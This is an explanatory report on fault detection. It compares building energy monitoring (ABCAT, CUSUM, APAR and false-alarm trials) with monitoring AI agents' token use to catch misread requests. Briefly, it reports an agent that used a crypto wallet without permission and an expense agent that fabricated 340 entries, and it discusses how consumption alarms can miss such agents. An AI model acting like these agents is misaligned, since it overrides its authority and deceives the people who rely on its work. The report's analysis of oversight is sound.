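Agents that understand their task can also run up large bills, and some of the heaviest use comes from waiting. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* analyses the software company's archive of 3,808 Codex sessions, 52 of which used half of all the input tokens. Those sessions ran in a mode that restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn until it reaches its goal. When the agent had to wait for something, it kept checking, and each check made the model reread a history of hundreds of thousands of tokens. An alarm on input tokens would have flagged these sessions at once, even though the agents had not misread their goals.

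Software faults can have a similar effect. In *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a Codex user reports a session that made 25,000 calls and produced no results. The user suspects that the program kept losing its place and retrying. The user first described 9.31 billion tokens from the wider period as "billed tokens", but withdrew the phrase because 97.9% of them were cached text that the program had sent again.

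The token count may be wrong. Another forum post, *Gpt-5.6*, reports that the billed output for some requests was about nine times what the model had generated. The user had asked for a single chess move, without tools. According to the post, the software was adding a running total again for each piece of reasoning. Earlier models produced only one piece per reply, so the fault didn't affect them. An operator who moved to the new model would have seen output tokens jump with no change in the agent's behavior.

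People can cause the spike as well. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month but was charged $14,000 in one day after attackers stole its access keys and used them to run Claude. TNW reports that Amazon employees inflated their token use to climb an internal leaderboard, which the company has since scrapped. Some very large bills are just what the work costs. TNW's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a developer who appears to have deliberately spent that much on coding agents.

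### Why the known cases are misleading

The Codex, DN42, accounting and Amazon cases all became news because of the money. If four misreadings had led to huge bills this year, journalists would have written the same four stories whether agents had misread ten requests or ten thousand. The coverage therefore can't be used to estimate a detection rate, since 40% of misreadings would show up in the bill in the first case and 0.04% in the second. It is even less useful here because the accounting case wasn't a misreading and it's doubtful that the other three were.

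Incidents discovered in other ways suggest what spending checks can miss. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that was working on a cryptocurrency trading app on 26 June. To test the app, the model needed tokens for a practice version of the Ethereum network. It failed to get free ones, so it used a wallet that already held some, without permission. The tokens had little real-world value, so a spending alarm would have had almost nothing to detect. This isn't clearly a misreading, because the model may well have understood its task and exceeded its authority anyway, but a misreading could add just as little to spending.

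In an anecdote on DZone, a site for programmers, an unnamed company's agent processed expense receipts. When it couldn't read a receipt, it made up plausible details instead of passing the receipt to a person. Over three weeks it created 340 false expense entries worth just over $47,000. This probably didn't raise the cost of running the agent, since inventing a restaurant probably takes no more tokens than flagging a faded receipt. The company's accountant found the entries, including one for a restaurant with the address of a parking garage, during a routine reconciliation.

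## How do buildings find faults from energy use?

Building faults can go unnoticed even longer than the false expense entries did, but many show up on the energy meters. A common one is heating and cooling running at the same time.

In many large buildings, a central air-handling unit cools the air and sends it through ducts to terminal boxes, each serving a room or a group of rooms. The box controls how much air enters and often has a hot-water coil to warm the air when the room gets too cold. If the coil's valve leaks, hot water trickles through all summer and warms the cooled air. When the room starts to warm, the controller lets in more cool air and the temperature returns to normal, but the owner pays for both the unneeded heat and the cooling that removes it. Schein, Bushby and colleagues (2003) describe this fault in *Results from Field Testing of Air Handling Unit and Variable Air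 Volume*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They point out that nobody complains of being too hot or too cold, so the fault can waste a lot of energy.

Such waste can last for years. *Persistence of Savings Obtained from Continuous Commissioning* (Turner, Claridge and colleagues, 2001) examines ten buildings at Texas A&M University after engineers had tuned their heating and cooling, a process called commissioning. Heating and cooling costs rose by an average of 12.1% over the next two years. *Final Report on Retrospective Testing and Application of an Automated Building Commissioning Analysis Tool* (Claridge, Lin and Bynum, 2009) reports that nobody identified the major increases until the two years had passed, and by then the excess had cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Development of New Whole Building Fault Detection and Diagnosis Techniques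 for Commissioning Persistence* (Lin, 2012) attributes the largest increases to broken components and changed control settings that didn't make anyone uncomfortable.

### The whole-building method

The Automated Building Commissioning Analysis Tool, or ABCAT, came out of the same university and is meant to catch such increases sooner. It works in four steps:

1. Engineers choose a healthy period, usually just after commissioning, and adjust a simulation of the building until its heating and cooling match the meters. Lin recommends at least a month of data covering a wide range of temperatures and humidity.
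2. The simulation predicts each later day's heating and cooling from that day's weather and the building's electricity use, which reflects the heat given off by lights and computers.
3. ABCAT subtracts the prediction from the metered figure.
4. It adds the difference to a running total, which it can also show in dollars.

A hot day raises both the prediction and the metered figure, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the weather's effect. A fault that adds a little energy use each day is hard to see on any one day, but it makes the running total climb steadily, while random errors mostly cancel out. Claridge and colleagues found the tool useful over weeks and months rather than from day to day.

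People hardly need such a tool to notice very large deviations. The Gibb Gilchrist Building normally used about 10 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of cooling a day, and a faulty meter added about 210 MMBtu a day to its readings. The utility noticed the problem and fixed the meter without ABCAT.

The nearby Bush Academic Building had a much smaller fault. In its healthy period, it used an average of 17.6 MMBtu of cooling energy a day, or about 5,200 kilowatt-hours, and the simulation's typical error was 2.05 MMBtu. From 11 February 2009, weekday cooling exceeded the prediction by an average of about 3.6 MMBtu a day. By the end of July, the excess had reached 453 MMBtu, which cost $4,530 at the assumed price of $10 per MMBtu, or roughly $820 a month.

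To find the cause, Claridge and colleagues changed the simulation's settings one at a time and compared the results with the meters. Cooling use had risen, especially in hot weather, and heating use had risen in warm weather but not in cold. A leaking hot-water valve would produce this pattern, because on a cold day the building needs the leaked heat anyway. The engineer who looked after the building confirmed that a valve was leaking in a unit that warms incoming outdoor air, so the building had been heating and cooling at the same time.

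Unusually low use can also indicate a fault. Weekend cooling in the same building was about a third below normal in two summer periods. Claridge and colleagues thought the cause might be a higher temperature setting or less intake of outdoor air. They asked the engineer but got no reply. In *Hybrid Model-based and Data-driven Fault Detection and Diagnostics for Commercial Buildings* (2016), Frank, Heaney and colleagues also treat low use as a probable fault, because failed equipment may use less energy.

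### The 30-day rule

People can disagree about whether a line on a plot is climbing, so Claridge and colleagues added a fixed rule. ABCAT reports a fault when consumption is more than one standard deviation from the prediction, in the same direction, for 30 days in a row. They chose 30 days because utilities typically read meters once a month.

In the Bush building, one standard deviation was about 2.05 MMBtu. If the predicted use for a day was 17.6 MMBtu, any reading above about 19.7 would count as high. The leak would typically raise that day's reading to 21.2. After 30 such days in a row, the rule would report a fault, and the leak would have wasted about 108 MMBtu, or $1,080. A single reading of 19.5 before then would restart the count.

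That makes moderate faults hard to detect with this rule. The leak raised consumption by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but the daily errors would push some readings below the limit. If those errors were independent and followed a bell curve, about 77% of days would count as high, and the chance that any given 30 days would all be high would be about 1 in 2,000. Claridge and colleagues describe detecting the leak from the running total.

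The same assumptions make false alarms look practically impossible. A healthy day has a 15.9% chance of being more than one standard deviation above the prediction, so the chance of 30 such days in a row is 0.159³⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴. An operator who trusted that figure would treat every alarm as proof of a fault.

However, the errors are not independent. If the simulation handles humid weather badly, its errors will all be in the same direction throughout a humid fortnight. A busy exam season could have a similar effect. Suppose the chance of a high day is still 15.9% overall, but rises to 80% when the previous day was high. The chance of 30 high days in a row is then 0.159 × 0.8²⁹, or about 1 in 4,000, which is more than 10²⁰ times the first figure. An operator with many buildings would see such runs from time to time.

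Lin checked how the errors behave in supposedly healthy periods from 11 buildings. One standard rule from factory quality control raises an alarm when four out of five consecutive readings are more than one standard deviation off in the same direction. With independent, bell-curve errors, that should happen about 0.3% of the time. The rule raised 60 alarms across the 11 periods. The longest run beyond one standard deviation lasted 11 days. If the errors had been independent, the chance of such a run starting on any given day would have been about two in a billion.

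Lin chose a limit of 20 days, well above the longest run. The choice is reasonable, but it doesn't provide a false-alarm rate, because Lin set the limit using the same 11 periods that it had to pass. It also depends on those periods having been healthy. If the 11-day run was a real fault, the limit could have been shorter.

Some faults never produce a long run of high days because their effect depends on the weather. *A temperature-based approach to detect abnormal building energy consumption* gives the example of a building that takes in 6% more outdoor air than it should. At 2 °C, the extra air helps cool the building, and chilled water use falls by about 10% of the normal maximum. At 32 °C, the extra air has to be cooled, and use rises by about 15%. In a spring with alternating warm and cool spells, high and low days would interrupt each other's runs and partly cancel out in the running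 total. The paper's method therefore sorts the days by outdoor temperature before looking for 20 in a row, which groups the high days at one end and the low days at the other.

### CUSUM

The 30-day rule ignores how far each day is above the limit and forgets everything after one normal day. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids both problems. The first step is to convert each day's error into standard deviations, written z. A running sum S then follows this formula:

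S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here, t is the day and k is an allowance for normal variation. Each day, the sum grows by the amount z exceeds k, or shrinks if z is below k, but it never falls below zero. The method raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit, h. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects unusually low readings.

This invented example uses k = 0.5 and h = 5:

| Day | z | Change in sum (z − 0.5) | S |
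|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | +1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.5 | +1.0 | 2.8 |
| 5 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 2.1 | +1.6 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 1.6 | +1.1 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 1.4 | +0.9 | 5.5 (alarm) |

The 30-day rule would have restarted its count on days 2 and 5. The older Shewhart chart, which normally flags a single reading more than three standard deviations off, would have raised no alarm. Schein and colleagues note that a CUSUM with k = 3 and h = 0 is equivalent to a Shewhart chart, so the two methods differ mainly in how much they use past readings.

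With these settings, a fault the size of the Bush leak would add about 1.25 to the sum each day and set off an alarm in about four days. If the errors on healthy days were independent and normally distributed, there would be a false alarm about once in 930 days. Correlated errors would cause false alarms more often, because a humid fortnight can raise the sum day after day, as a leak does.

*Application of Control Charts for Detecting Faults in Variable-Air-Volume Boxes* (Schein and House, 2003) introduced VPACC, a NIST tool that uses CUSUM to detect faults in terminal boxes. VPACC tracks airflow and temperature rather than energy. One of its sums compares the air entering and leaving the heating coil when the valve should be shut, so it can catch a leaking valve directly.

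*Results from Field Testing of Embedded Air Handling Unit and Variable Air* (Schein, 2006) gives the example of a box with a maximum airflow of 1,000 cubic feet a minute. The box delivers 150 cubic feet a minute more than it should, and one standard deviation is 20, so z is 7.5. Each minute, the sum grows by z minus k. With k set to 3, it grows by 4.5 a minute and passes the limit of 1,000 after 223 minutes.

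VPACC resets the sum to zero every 360 minutes so that small, steady errors don't eventually cause an alarm. But the reset can also hide a real fault. A constant excess of 110 cubic feet a minute gives a z of 5.5, and the sum reaches only 900 before each reset, so the box could deliver too much air for years without an alarm. Schein chose the settings to keep false alarms low, even if that meant missing some real faults, because false alarms waste maintenance staff's limited time and make them stop trusting the tool.

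Schein and colleagues also ran VPACC on nine boxes at a community college for 20 weeks. Two boxes raised one alarm each, while another raised 1,478. In three of those weeks, airflow dropped suddenly in five boxes at the same times, which suggested that the fault was in the air-handling unit that supplied them. Monitoring each box separately would not have revealed that the drops coincided.

Correlation can be removed from the errors before they enter the sum. *A robust fault detection and diagnosis strategy for pressure-independent VAV terminals* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) applies CUSUM to statistically independent errors. A common way to get such errors is to subtract the part of each error that can be predicted from the previous one. This also removes some of the evidence of a lasting fault. If the correlation from one day to the next is 0.8, a steady shift of one standard deviation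 shrinks to a third of one. False alarms become more predictable, but real faults take longer to detect.

### Checking the equipment directly

Engineers can also look for faults without predicting energy use. NIST's APAR (AHU Performance Assessment Rules) is a set of 28 rules for air-handling units (AHUs). House and Vaezi-Nejad tested it on simulated and real data in *An Expert Rule Set For Fault Detection In Air-Handling Units*. APAR first uses the commands sent to the unit's valves and dampers (the flaps that control airflow) to work out what the unit is meant to be doing. It then checks whether the temperatures and commands are consistent with that.

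If the unit is drawing in only outdoor air, for example, the air just inside it should be about as warm as the air outside. If the heating and cooling valves are both supposed to be shut, the air should leave the unit at about the temperature it had before reaching them. At one office building in Schein's tests, the air came out about 3 °C warmer, and staff found a leak in the heating valve.

Another rule flags a heating valve that is open while the unit is drawing in extra outdoor air to cool the building. Schein and colleagues saw this at two sites. In a federal office building, it lasted 25 minutes, and staff traced it to faulty control logic and fixed it. On a university campus, it lasted 19 hours, but staff weren't able to investigate.

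| | Whole-building energy (ABCAT) | Equipment rules (APAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Energy meters, weather, a simulation of the building | Temperatures and commands from each unit |
| Reference | Predicted energy use | Physical consistency |
| Time to an alarm | 30 days under the fixed rule | An hour or more |
| Information about the cause | A few likely causes | A list of possible faults in one unit |
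| Typical blind spot | Small faults, or faults present in the healthy period | Faults that the sensors can't distinguish from normal operation |

APAR is much faster and gives staff a place to start looking, but it depends on having the right sensors. Without a sensor for the mixture of outdoor and returning air, nine of the 28 rules stop working. A leaking heating valve can also be hard to detect while the cooling coil is running, unless there is a sensor between the two. The whole-building method works without identifying the source of the heat, because any leak that the cooling system has to offset raises cooling use.

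According to Frank and colleagues, most commercial tools use rules, but a rule written for one building rarely applies to another without changes. Whole-building methods need fewer sensors and less setup, but Lin expects them to catch mainly larger problems, such as those that raise energy use by 5% or more.

### What carries over to agents

The most important difference between buildings and agents is that buildings have a thermostat. When a valve leaks, the controller keeps correcting the temperature, and each correction uses energy, so the leak shows up in the energy figures. Agents have no comparable mechanism for correcting a misread request. An agent that summarises the wrong quarter's complaints does no extra work that would reveal the mistake.

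A closer match to simultaneous heating and cooling is an agent that repeatedly breaks and repairs the same file until the tests pass. The agent pursues the correct goal and gets the right result, but it uses extra resources on changes that cancel each other out. The success of energy monitoring in buildings is therefore better evidence that resource alarms can detect wasteful runs than that they can detect misread goals.

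Agents also have no equivalent of outdoor temperature. Temperature works well as a predictor because it has a large effect on energy use, is easy to measure, and doesn't change when a valve leaks. The length of a request is easy to measure too, but two ten-word requests can involve very different amounts of work. The number of documents an agent reads would probably predict its token use much better, but misreading the goal can change that number. If an agent reads three times as many complaints as it should, a baseline adjusted for the number of complaints will rise as well, and the run will look normal.

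Buildings also repeat the same job every day. ABCAT had more than ten months of healthy data for the Bush building, followed by more than five months of data with the fault. Many agent requests happen only once. A scheduled job, such as a nightly digest, is more like a building, and a CUSUM could compare each night's consumption with the usual amount. If a misread instruction raised consumption by 1.5 standard deviations every night, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would typically take five or six nights to raise an alarm. That could be useful for a job that runs for months, but not for a single report.

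A CUSUM could also use each step of a single run as a separate reading, but the steps are far from independent. One long document early in the run raises the input count at every later step, because the model rereads it each time. The sum would keep growing because of a single event that may have been appropriate.

Finding a healthy period is also harder for agents. Engineers tune a building before ABCAT learns its normal energy use, but an operator who collects a few weeks of agent runs may not know which ones followed the right goal. Frank and colleagues warn that methods based purely on past data can't detect faults already present in that data. If an agent has misunderstood "last quarter" since its first day, the misreading is part of its baseline. Somebody would have to check what the agent was trying to do in those early runs, not just whether they finished.

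Even a good baseline can go out of date. At the Vertigo Building in the Netherlands, occupants complained about the temperature on Monday mornings, so the operator allowed the radiators to start earlier. Weekend heating then rose well above the prediction, probably because of this change. The heating was working as the operator intended, but the baseline was based on the old settings. An agent could cause the same kind of false alarm if it switches to a new model or is told to check its work more carefully.

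Consistency rules like those in APAR may transfer to AI agents more easily, since they don't need a prediction of normal consumption. If a user asks only for a summary, a command to delete files is suspicious however few tokens it uses. Checking such a rule requires a list of the agent's actions, rather than its total consumption, and a description of what the request allowed. Somebody can write that description in advance if the request is clear, but for a vague request such as "clean up the old branches", the rule's author has to guess what the user meant, just as the agent does.

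## How many building alarms are false?

In a controlled trial, three fault detectors raised alarms on 36–86% of the days when the equipment was working properly. Alarms from buildings in ordinary use are harder to judge because someone has to find out what, if anything, was wrong at the time, and the records are often too poor for that.

### Eighteen alarms from ABCAT

Claridge and colleagues applied ABCAT's 30-day rule to old records from five teaching buildings at Texas A&M, covering about 15 building-years between 1996 and 2000. The rule flagged 18 faults, 8 in cooling and 10 in heating. Historical records confirmed one of the cooling faults and six of the heating faults.

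The other 11 alarms are unconfirmed, but any of them may have flagged a real fault. The meter data had gaps in quality and the maintenance records were incomplete, so a real fault could easily have gone unrecorded. The rule's precision was therefore between 39% (7 of 18) and 100%.

The seven confirmed alarms are weaker evidence than they seem. Judging by the notes on each building, all seven came from the Kleberg Center. A problem with its hot-water meter caused five of them by making heating use look too low. The other two, one for heating and one for cooling, came from a single set of problems that developed there after April 1999. So the records confirm a fault in the building itself for only two of the 18 alarms. Claridge and colleagues suspected that meter trouble caused three more.

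Meter problems also distorted ABCAT's results in its live tests. At a computing centre in Austin, measured cooling energy fell after a meter calibration in October 2005. The total eventually came to 7,651 MMBtu less than predicted, worth $76,510 at the assumed price, though the building may not have saved any energy. In an Omaha office tower, a failed sensor on the hot water return made heating use appear much too low.

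Whether an alarm caused by a metering error counts as false depends on who receives it. A utility that bills by the meter would want to know about the error, but an engineer looking for wasted heat would search the building needlessly. Agents' resource records can also be wrong. In one case, software apparently billed a user for nine times the output a model had generated. It makes sense to check the usage counter before investigating the agent.

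The buildings without alarms are hard to interpret too. One went three years without an alarm, and in another the cooling total stayed within about 1% of the prediction for four years. That is encouraging if both buildings were working properly, but nobody independently established on which days they were, so the test can't provide a false-alarm rate.

### A trial with known answers

Lin, Kramer and Granderson (2020), in *Building fault detection and diagnostics*, avoided this problem by creating the faults themselves or taking them from earlier experiments and simulations. They assembled 75 days of minute-by-minute data from air-handling units. On 28 of the days the unit had no fault, and on the other 47 it had one known fault, such as a stuck damper, a leaking valve or an outdoor temperature sensor that read 4 °F too high.

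The researchers tested two commercial tools and their own version of NIST's APAR rules. The vendors received a description of the equipment and the data, but not the list of faulty days, and they ran their tools with the default thresholds.

| Result | Range across the three tools | Approximate number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on a faulty day | 70–94% | 33–44 of 47 |
| Faulty day missed | 26% or less | 12 or fewer of 47 |
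| Alarm on a healthy day | 36–86% | 10–24 of 28 |
| Healthy day correctly cleared | 11–57% | 3–16 of 28 |
| No result | 4% for APAR, none for the others | 3 of 75 |

The tool with the highest detection rate also had the highest false-alarm rate. It flagged 94% of the faulty days and 86% of the healthy ones. About 65% of its alarms were correct, but 63% of the days in the test were faulty, so an operator who assumed a fault every day would have been right almost as often.

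The tools were worse at identifying causes. They named the right fault on 51–66% of the faulty days, even though Lin and colleagues accepted an answer if the right fault appeared anywhere in a tool's list of suggestions. The tools' performance also did not differ significantly between mild and severe faults, which is surprising because a useful detector should find severe faults more easily.

The data include only 28 healthy days, so each one moves the false-alarm rate by about 3.6 percentage points. An operator who adjusted the thresholds to a particular building could probably do better. Lin and colleagues consider the data too limited to rank the tools or judge the technology in general, although the commercial tools did better overall than APAR.

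### What counts as a fault?

A false-alarm rate also depends on the definition of a fault. *A performance evaluation framework for building fault detection and diagnosis algorithms* (Frank, Lin and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of definition, using the example of a chilled-water valve that is stuck open. The unit is faulty under a condition-based definition for as long as the valve is stuck. It is faulty under a behaviour-based definition only when it does something improper, such as heating and cooling at the same time. It is faulty under an outcome-based definition only when a measured result, such as chilled-water use, differs too much from the expected value.

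In an invented example, records cover 200 days, and the valve is stuck on 100 of them. On 40 of those 100 days the unit heats and cools at the same time, and on 20 of those 40 its chilled-water use is clearly too high. An alarm goes off on 60 days: all 40 days of heating and cooling together, 10 other days when the valve is stuck, and 10 days when the valve is working.

| Definition of a fault | Faulty days | Faulty days missed | False-alarm rate | Precision |
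|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition: the valve is stuck | 100 | 50 | 10 of 100 (10%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |
| Behaviour: heating and cooling together | 40 | 0 | 20 of 160 (13%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Outcome: chilled-water use too high | 20 | 0 | 40 of 180 (22%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The alarm is identical in all three rows. Frank and colleagues explain that a condition-based definition generally gives fewer false alarms and more missed faults than an outcome-based one. The trial by Lin and colleagues used the condition-based definition, so a demanding definition didn't cause its high false-alarm rates.

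For an agent, the condition would be a wrong goal, the behaviour would be an action that the request didn't call for, and the outcome could be unusual consumption. If a study defines a fault as unusual consumption, a resource alarm will look very accurate because it detects nearly the same thing. If a fault means a wrong goal, alarms from retry loops and long but legitimate jobs are false, so the condition-based definition is not the lenient one for agents. In the valve example, all the excess use comes from the fault, but an agent can use too much while pursuing the right goal.

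A false-alarm rate also depends on the unit of time it covers. If a detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any hour, and the hours are independent, its chance of at least one in a day is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or 21%. For this reason, Frank and colleagues warn against comparing an hourly rate with one based on single readings. Similarly, a detector that checks each step of an agent's run, with a 1% false-alarm rate per step, would flag about 39% of healthy 50-step runs.

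The six experts whom Frank and colleagues interviewed said that commercial building tools commonly have a delay setting, which holds back an alarm until a problem has persisted or recurred. This suppresses brief false alarms but also delays reports of real faults.

### Small faults and false alarms

Even with a condition-based definition, somebody has to decide how small a fault can be and still count. An air conditioner with 1% less airflow than it should have is technically faulty, but nobody would notice. *Evaluating Fault Detection and Diagnostics Tools with Simulations of Multiple Vapor Compression* (Yuill, Cheung and Braun, 2014) therefore classifies faults in air conditioners by their effect on cooling capacity and efficiency. For example, if a fault cuts efficiency by 4%, an alarm is correct when the threshold for counting the unit as faulty is a 2.5% loss, but false when the threshold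 is 5%.

Yuill and colleagues tested three widely used tools, including one that is part of California's energy code. They used 14,074 simulated cases and 607 laboratory measurements from nine air conditioners. The faults included too much or too little refrigerant, blocked airflow and leaking compressor valves.

The researchers called the false-alarm rates "surprisingly high", and the rates barely changed with the limit. The researchers had expected them to rise as the limit was relaxed, because the supposedly healthy group would then include units with larger faults. The flat rates suggest that the alarms depended little on how much a fault mattered.

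False-alarm rates were 1.33 to 1.75 times as high with the simulated data as with the laboratory data for limits of 2.5% and above. Yuill and colleagues think this is partly because the laboratory tests focused on refrigerant faults and one standard set of temperatures, which the tools' developers had probably focused on too. The simulations covered a wider range of conditions more evenly.

One tool gave 8,726 responses to the simulated cases and reported "no fault" in only 108 of them, and 99 of those 108 units were faulty. A tool like this misses very few faults, but only because it flags almost everything. *Validation of a Fault-Modeling Equipped Vapor Compression System Model* (Yuill, Cheung and Braun, 2014) compared six tools and found the opposite problem in the one with the fewest false alarms, which missed many faults because its developers had set looser tolerances.

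### How common are building faults?

The share of alarms that are false also depends on the base rate of faults. Yuill and Braun called this rate "an important unknown" in their 2014 workshop slides, *An Evaluator for FDD Algorithms*.

The largest set of figures comes from *Empirical analysis of the prevalence of HVAC faults in commercial buildings* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They collected fault reports from six software companies and one large property owner, covering more than 60,000 pieces of equipment and over 90 types of fault. The paper gives no results for the packaged rooftop units, which made up about 8,000 of the total.

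| | Air-handling units | Terminal boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 3,660 | 53,865 |
| Share reported faulty on an average day | 40% | 30% |
| Average reports per unit per month | 3 | 1 |
| Most common problem, and share of units that ever had it | Supply air not at its set temperature, 55% | Abnormal room temperature, 46%, tied with faulty room sensors |

Software reported these faults, so they include false alarms. Crowe and colleagues did not measure how many, although preliminary results from site visits suggested that the reports were generally reliable.

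The false-alarm rate makes an enormous difference to what the 40% means. If a share p of units is faulty, the share that the software reports is r = dp + f(1 − p), where d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Rearranging this gives p = (r − f) / (d − f). With 40% of air-handling units reported faulty and an assumed detection rate of 80%, the results are as follows:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Units actually faulty | Reports that are correct |
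|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 86% |
| 25% | 27% | 55% |
| 36% | 9% | 18% |

The 36% in the last row is the lowest false-alarm rate in the trial by Lin and colleagues. The highest, 86%, can't be typical of these buildings, because at that rate the software would have flagged most of the air-handling units every day. The tools in the field evidently raise alarms less readily than the worst one in the trial, but that doesn't show whether most of their reports are correct.

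The companies' tools also seem to differ greatly in how often they report faults. *Analysis of Automated Fault Detection and Diagnostics Records* (Ebrahimifakhar, Yuill and colleagues, 2021), from an earlier stage of the project, counted the days each fault appeared on each unit. One company's data had 2.9 million such records for 2,174 rooftop units, or about 1,355 per unit. Another's had 349,000 for 5,843 units, or about 60 per unit. The buildings and monitoring periods differed, but they seem unlikely to explain a 23-fold gap. The tools' fault definitions and thresholds probably matter a lot.

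Equipment surveys suggest that many reported faults are real. Ebrahimifakhar and colleagues cite a 2004 analysis of field studies covering 503 rooftop units, which found the wrong amount of refrigerant in 46% and problems with the outdoor-air cooling controls in 64%. These figures are old and concern different equipment from the units in the table, but they show that a high base rate of faults is plausible. Misread requests are probably rarer in agents' runs than faults are in such equipment, which would lower precision.

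### What engineers found on site

Kelsey and Cohen's 2012 paper *Artificial Neural Networks vs. Grey Matter* compared a commercial fault detector with their own engineering firm's investigation of two office buildings in Silicon Valley. The software and the engineers used the same data from the buildings' control systems, and the engineers also inspected the sites. The problems that both found were worth about $67,000 a year in potential energy savings. Those that only the software found were worth another $17,600, and those that only the engineers found were worth $183,000.

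Almost all of the software's findings matched something the engineers had found, which suggests that few of its alarms were false. It missed much more than it falsely reported. However, Kelsey and Cohen compared the software with a service their own firm sells, and the savings are estimates.

In the clearest false alarm, the software reported that a boiler was running unnecessarily. It seemed to assume a way of controlling the boiler that the building didn't use. It also estimated that the supposed fault cost more than the site's entire annual gas bill, which was a reason to doubt the alarm. But investigating it led the engineers to a real and expensive fault. The building was barely using the heat from its on-site generator. Hot water was losing heat as it flowed through boilers that weren't firing, and somebody had disabled the control that lowers the water temperature when less heat is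 needed.

The software correctly reported that an exhaust fan was running when the pressure in the building was too low to need it. A building engineer might still have dismissed the alarm as false, because the fan was following the manufacturer's control sequence. The fault was in the sequence itself. A person reviewing an agent's run could make the same mistake by checking that the agent followed its plan without checking whether the plan matched the request.

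The software's advantage was coverage. It found faults in individual terminal boxes, whereas engineers normally inspect only a sample of these.

### How operators respond

Crowe and colleagues found that building staff receive an average of 245 fault reports a month per building, counting repeated reports of the same fault on the same unit only once. By their averages, a large building with 30 air-handling units and 445 terminal boxes would get about 535 a month.

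Staff have little time to deal with these reports. Lin and colleagues also surveyed organisations that use such software and found a median labour cost of $15,000 per building per year. At the $125 an hour they assumed, that pays for 120 hours a year, or 10 hours a month. Spread over 245 reports, that is about two and a half minutes each, including the time to make repairs. This is only a rough estimate, because the two studies cover different buildings and one figure is a median and the other an average, but staff plainly can't investigate every report.

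Some reports stay open for a long time. In air-handling units with a supply-air humidity fault, the software reported the fault on 43% of days on average. Crowe and colleagues suggest that operators may tolerate some faults because they seem minor or are difficult or expensive to fix, but had no data on the reasons. A false alarm that nobody had switched off would look the same in the records as a real fault that operators tolerated.

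Even so, the software seems to be useful. Among 26 organisations that gave Lin and colleagues their energy figures, the median saving since installation was 8%, and results ranged from a 1% increase in energy use to a 31% reduction. Many of them were probably making other improvements at the same time, which would account for some of the saving. The organisations were also early adopters, who may be more willing than most to sort through alarms.

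### Setting false alarms against the energy saved

Another way to judge an alarm is to subtract the cost of its mistakes from the savings it makes possible. Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa (2026), in *Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture for building system diagnostic support*, present a model that does this for heating and cooling. Leaving out the energy that the detector itself uses, which hardly matters in an office building, the calculation is:

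net saving = (detection rate × waste − false-alarm rate × cost) / (1 + waste)

Waste is the extra energy that faults use, and cost is the energy that goes into responding to false alarms, such as unnecessary repairs and replacement parts. Both are shares of what a fault-free building would use for heating and cooling. Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa assume that waste is between 10% and 40% and cost is between 1% and 10%, so the midpoints are 25% and 5.5%. They took detection and false-alarm rates from published studies and ran a million random combinations for each method. These are some of the results for office buildings, with one row added for comparison:

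| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 11–39% | 0–5% | 4.9% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 17–100% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Language model without extra training | 13–59% | 10–27% | 6.4% |
| Language model with extra training | 98–100% | 0–2% | 19.8% |
| Added: an alarm that is always on | 100% | 100% | 15.6% |

The published false-alarm rates are far below the 36–86% that Lin and colleagues measured. Different equipment and faults may account for some of the gap. Another likely reason is that methods learned from data work best on similar data, and the vendors in the trial had to handle units they hadn't seen. Many of the studies that Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa examined didn't report enough to calculate a false-alarm rate. Calculating it from the usual measures, precision and detection rate, also requires knowing the share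 of faulty cases.

The last row applies the formula, with the midpoint values, to an alarm that never switches off. Such an alarm provides no information, yet its calculated saving is higher than that of every method in the paper except the language model with extra training. The saving is this high because it is calculated as if staff promptly repaired every fault they were alerted to, and because a false alarm wastes little energy compared with a real fault. With two and a half minutes for each report, staff couldn't respond to such an alarm and would soon stop looking at it.

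## How much does an agent's consumption vary when nothing is wrong?

An alarm has to be less sensitive when healthy runs vary more, or it will go off on them. In the Bush building, the simulation's typical error was about 12% of average cooling use. Agents vary roughly three times as much, even when repeating the same task, because the model's output is partly random. One run may open the right file first, while the next takes twenty steps to find it and rereads a growing history at each step.

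### Repeating an identical task

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. On average, a model's most expensive run on a given problem cost about twice as much as its cheapest.

The paper also reports that consumption differed by a factor of up to 30 between runs on the same problem, though that maximum may come from comparing runs by different models.

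Other experiments found similar variation. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), an agent repeated tasks ten times each. The run that used the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the run that used the fewest, and the ratio was above 2 in roughly 72% of cases. Ten runs naturally span a wider range than four, so this is about the same amount of variation. *TokenCast* (2026) found a wide spread on all four of its benchmarks when a newer model, GPT-5.4, repeated 48 tasks at least eight times each.

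Many of these runs failed, and nobody checked whether the agents had understood the requests, so the figures don't describe only runs where nothing was wrong. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) offers a clearer case. Its system, CoCo-Prover, solved the same 30 problems in all three runs with each model, so only the cost varied. The variation was modest, but each total covered ten problems, so cheap and expensive attempts partly cancelled out. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats steady costs as part of reliability, separate from getting the same result each time.

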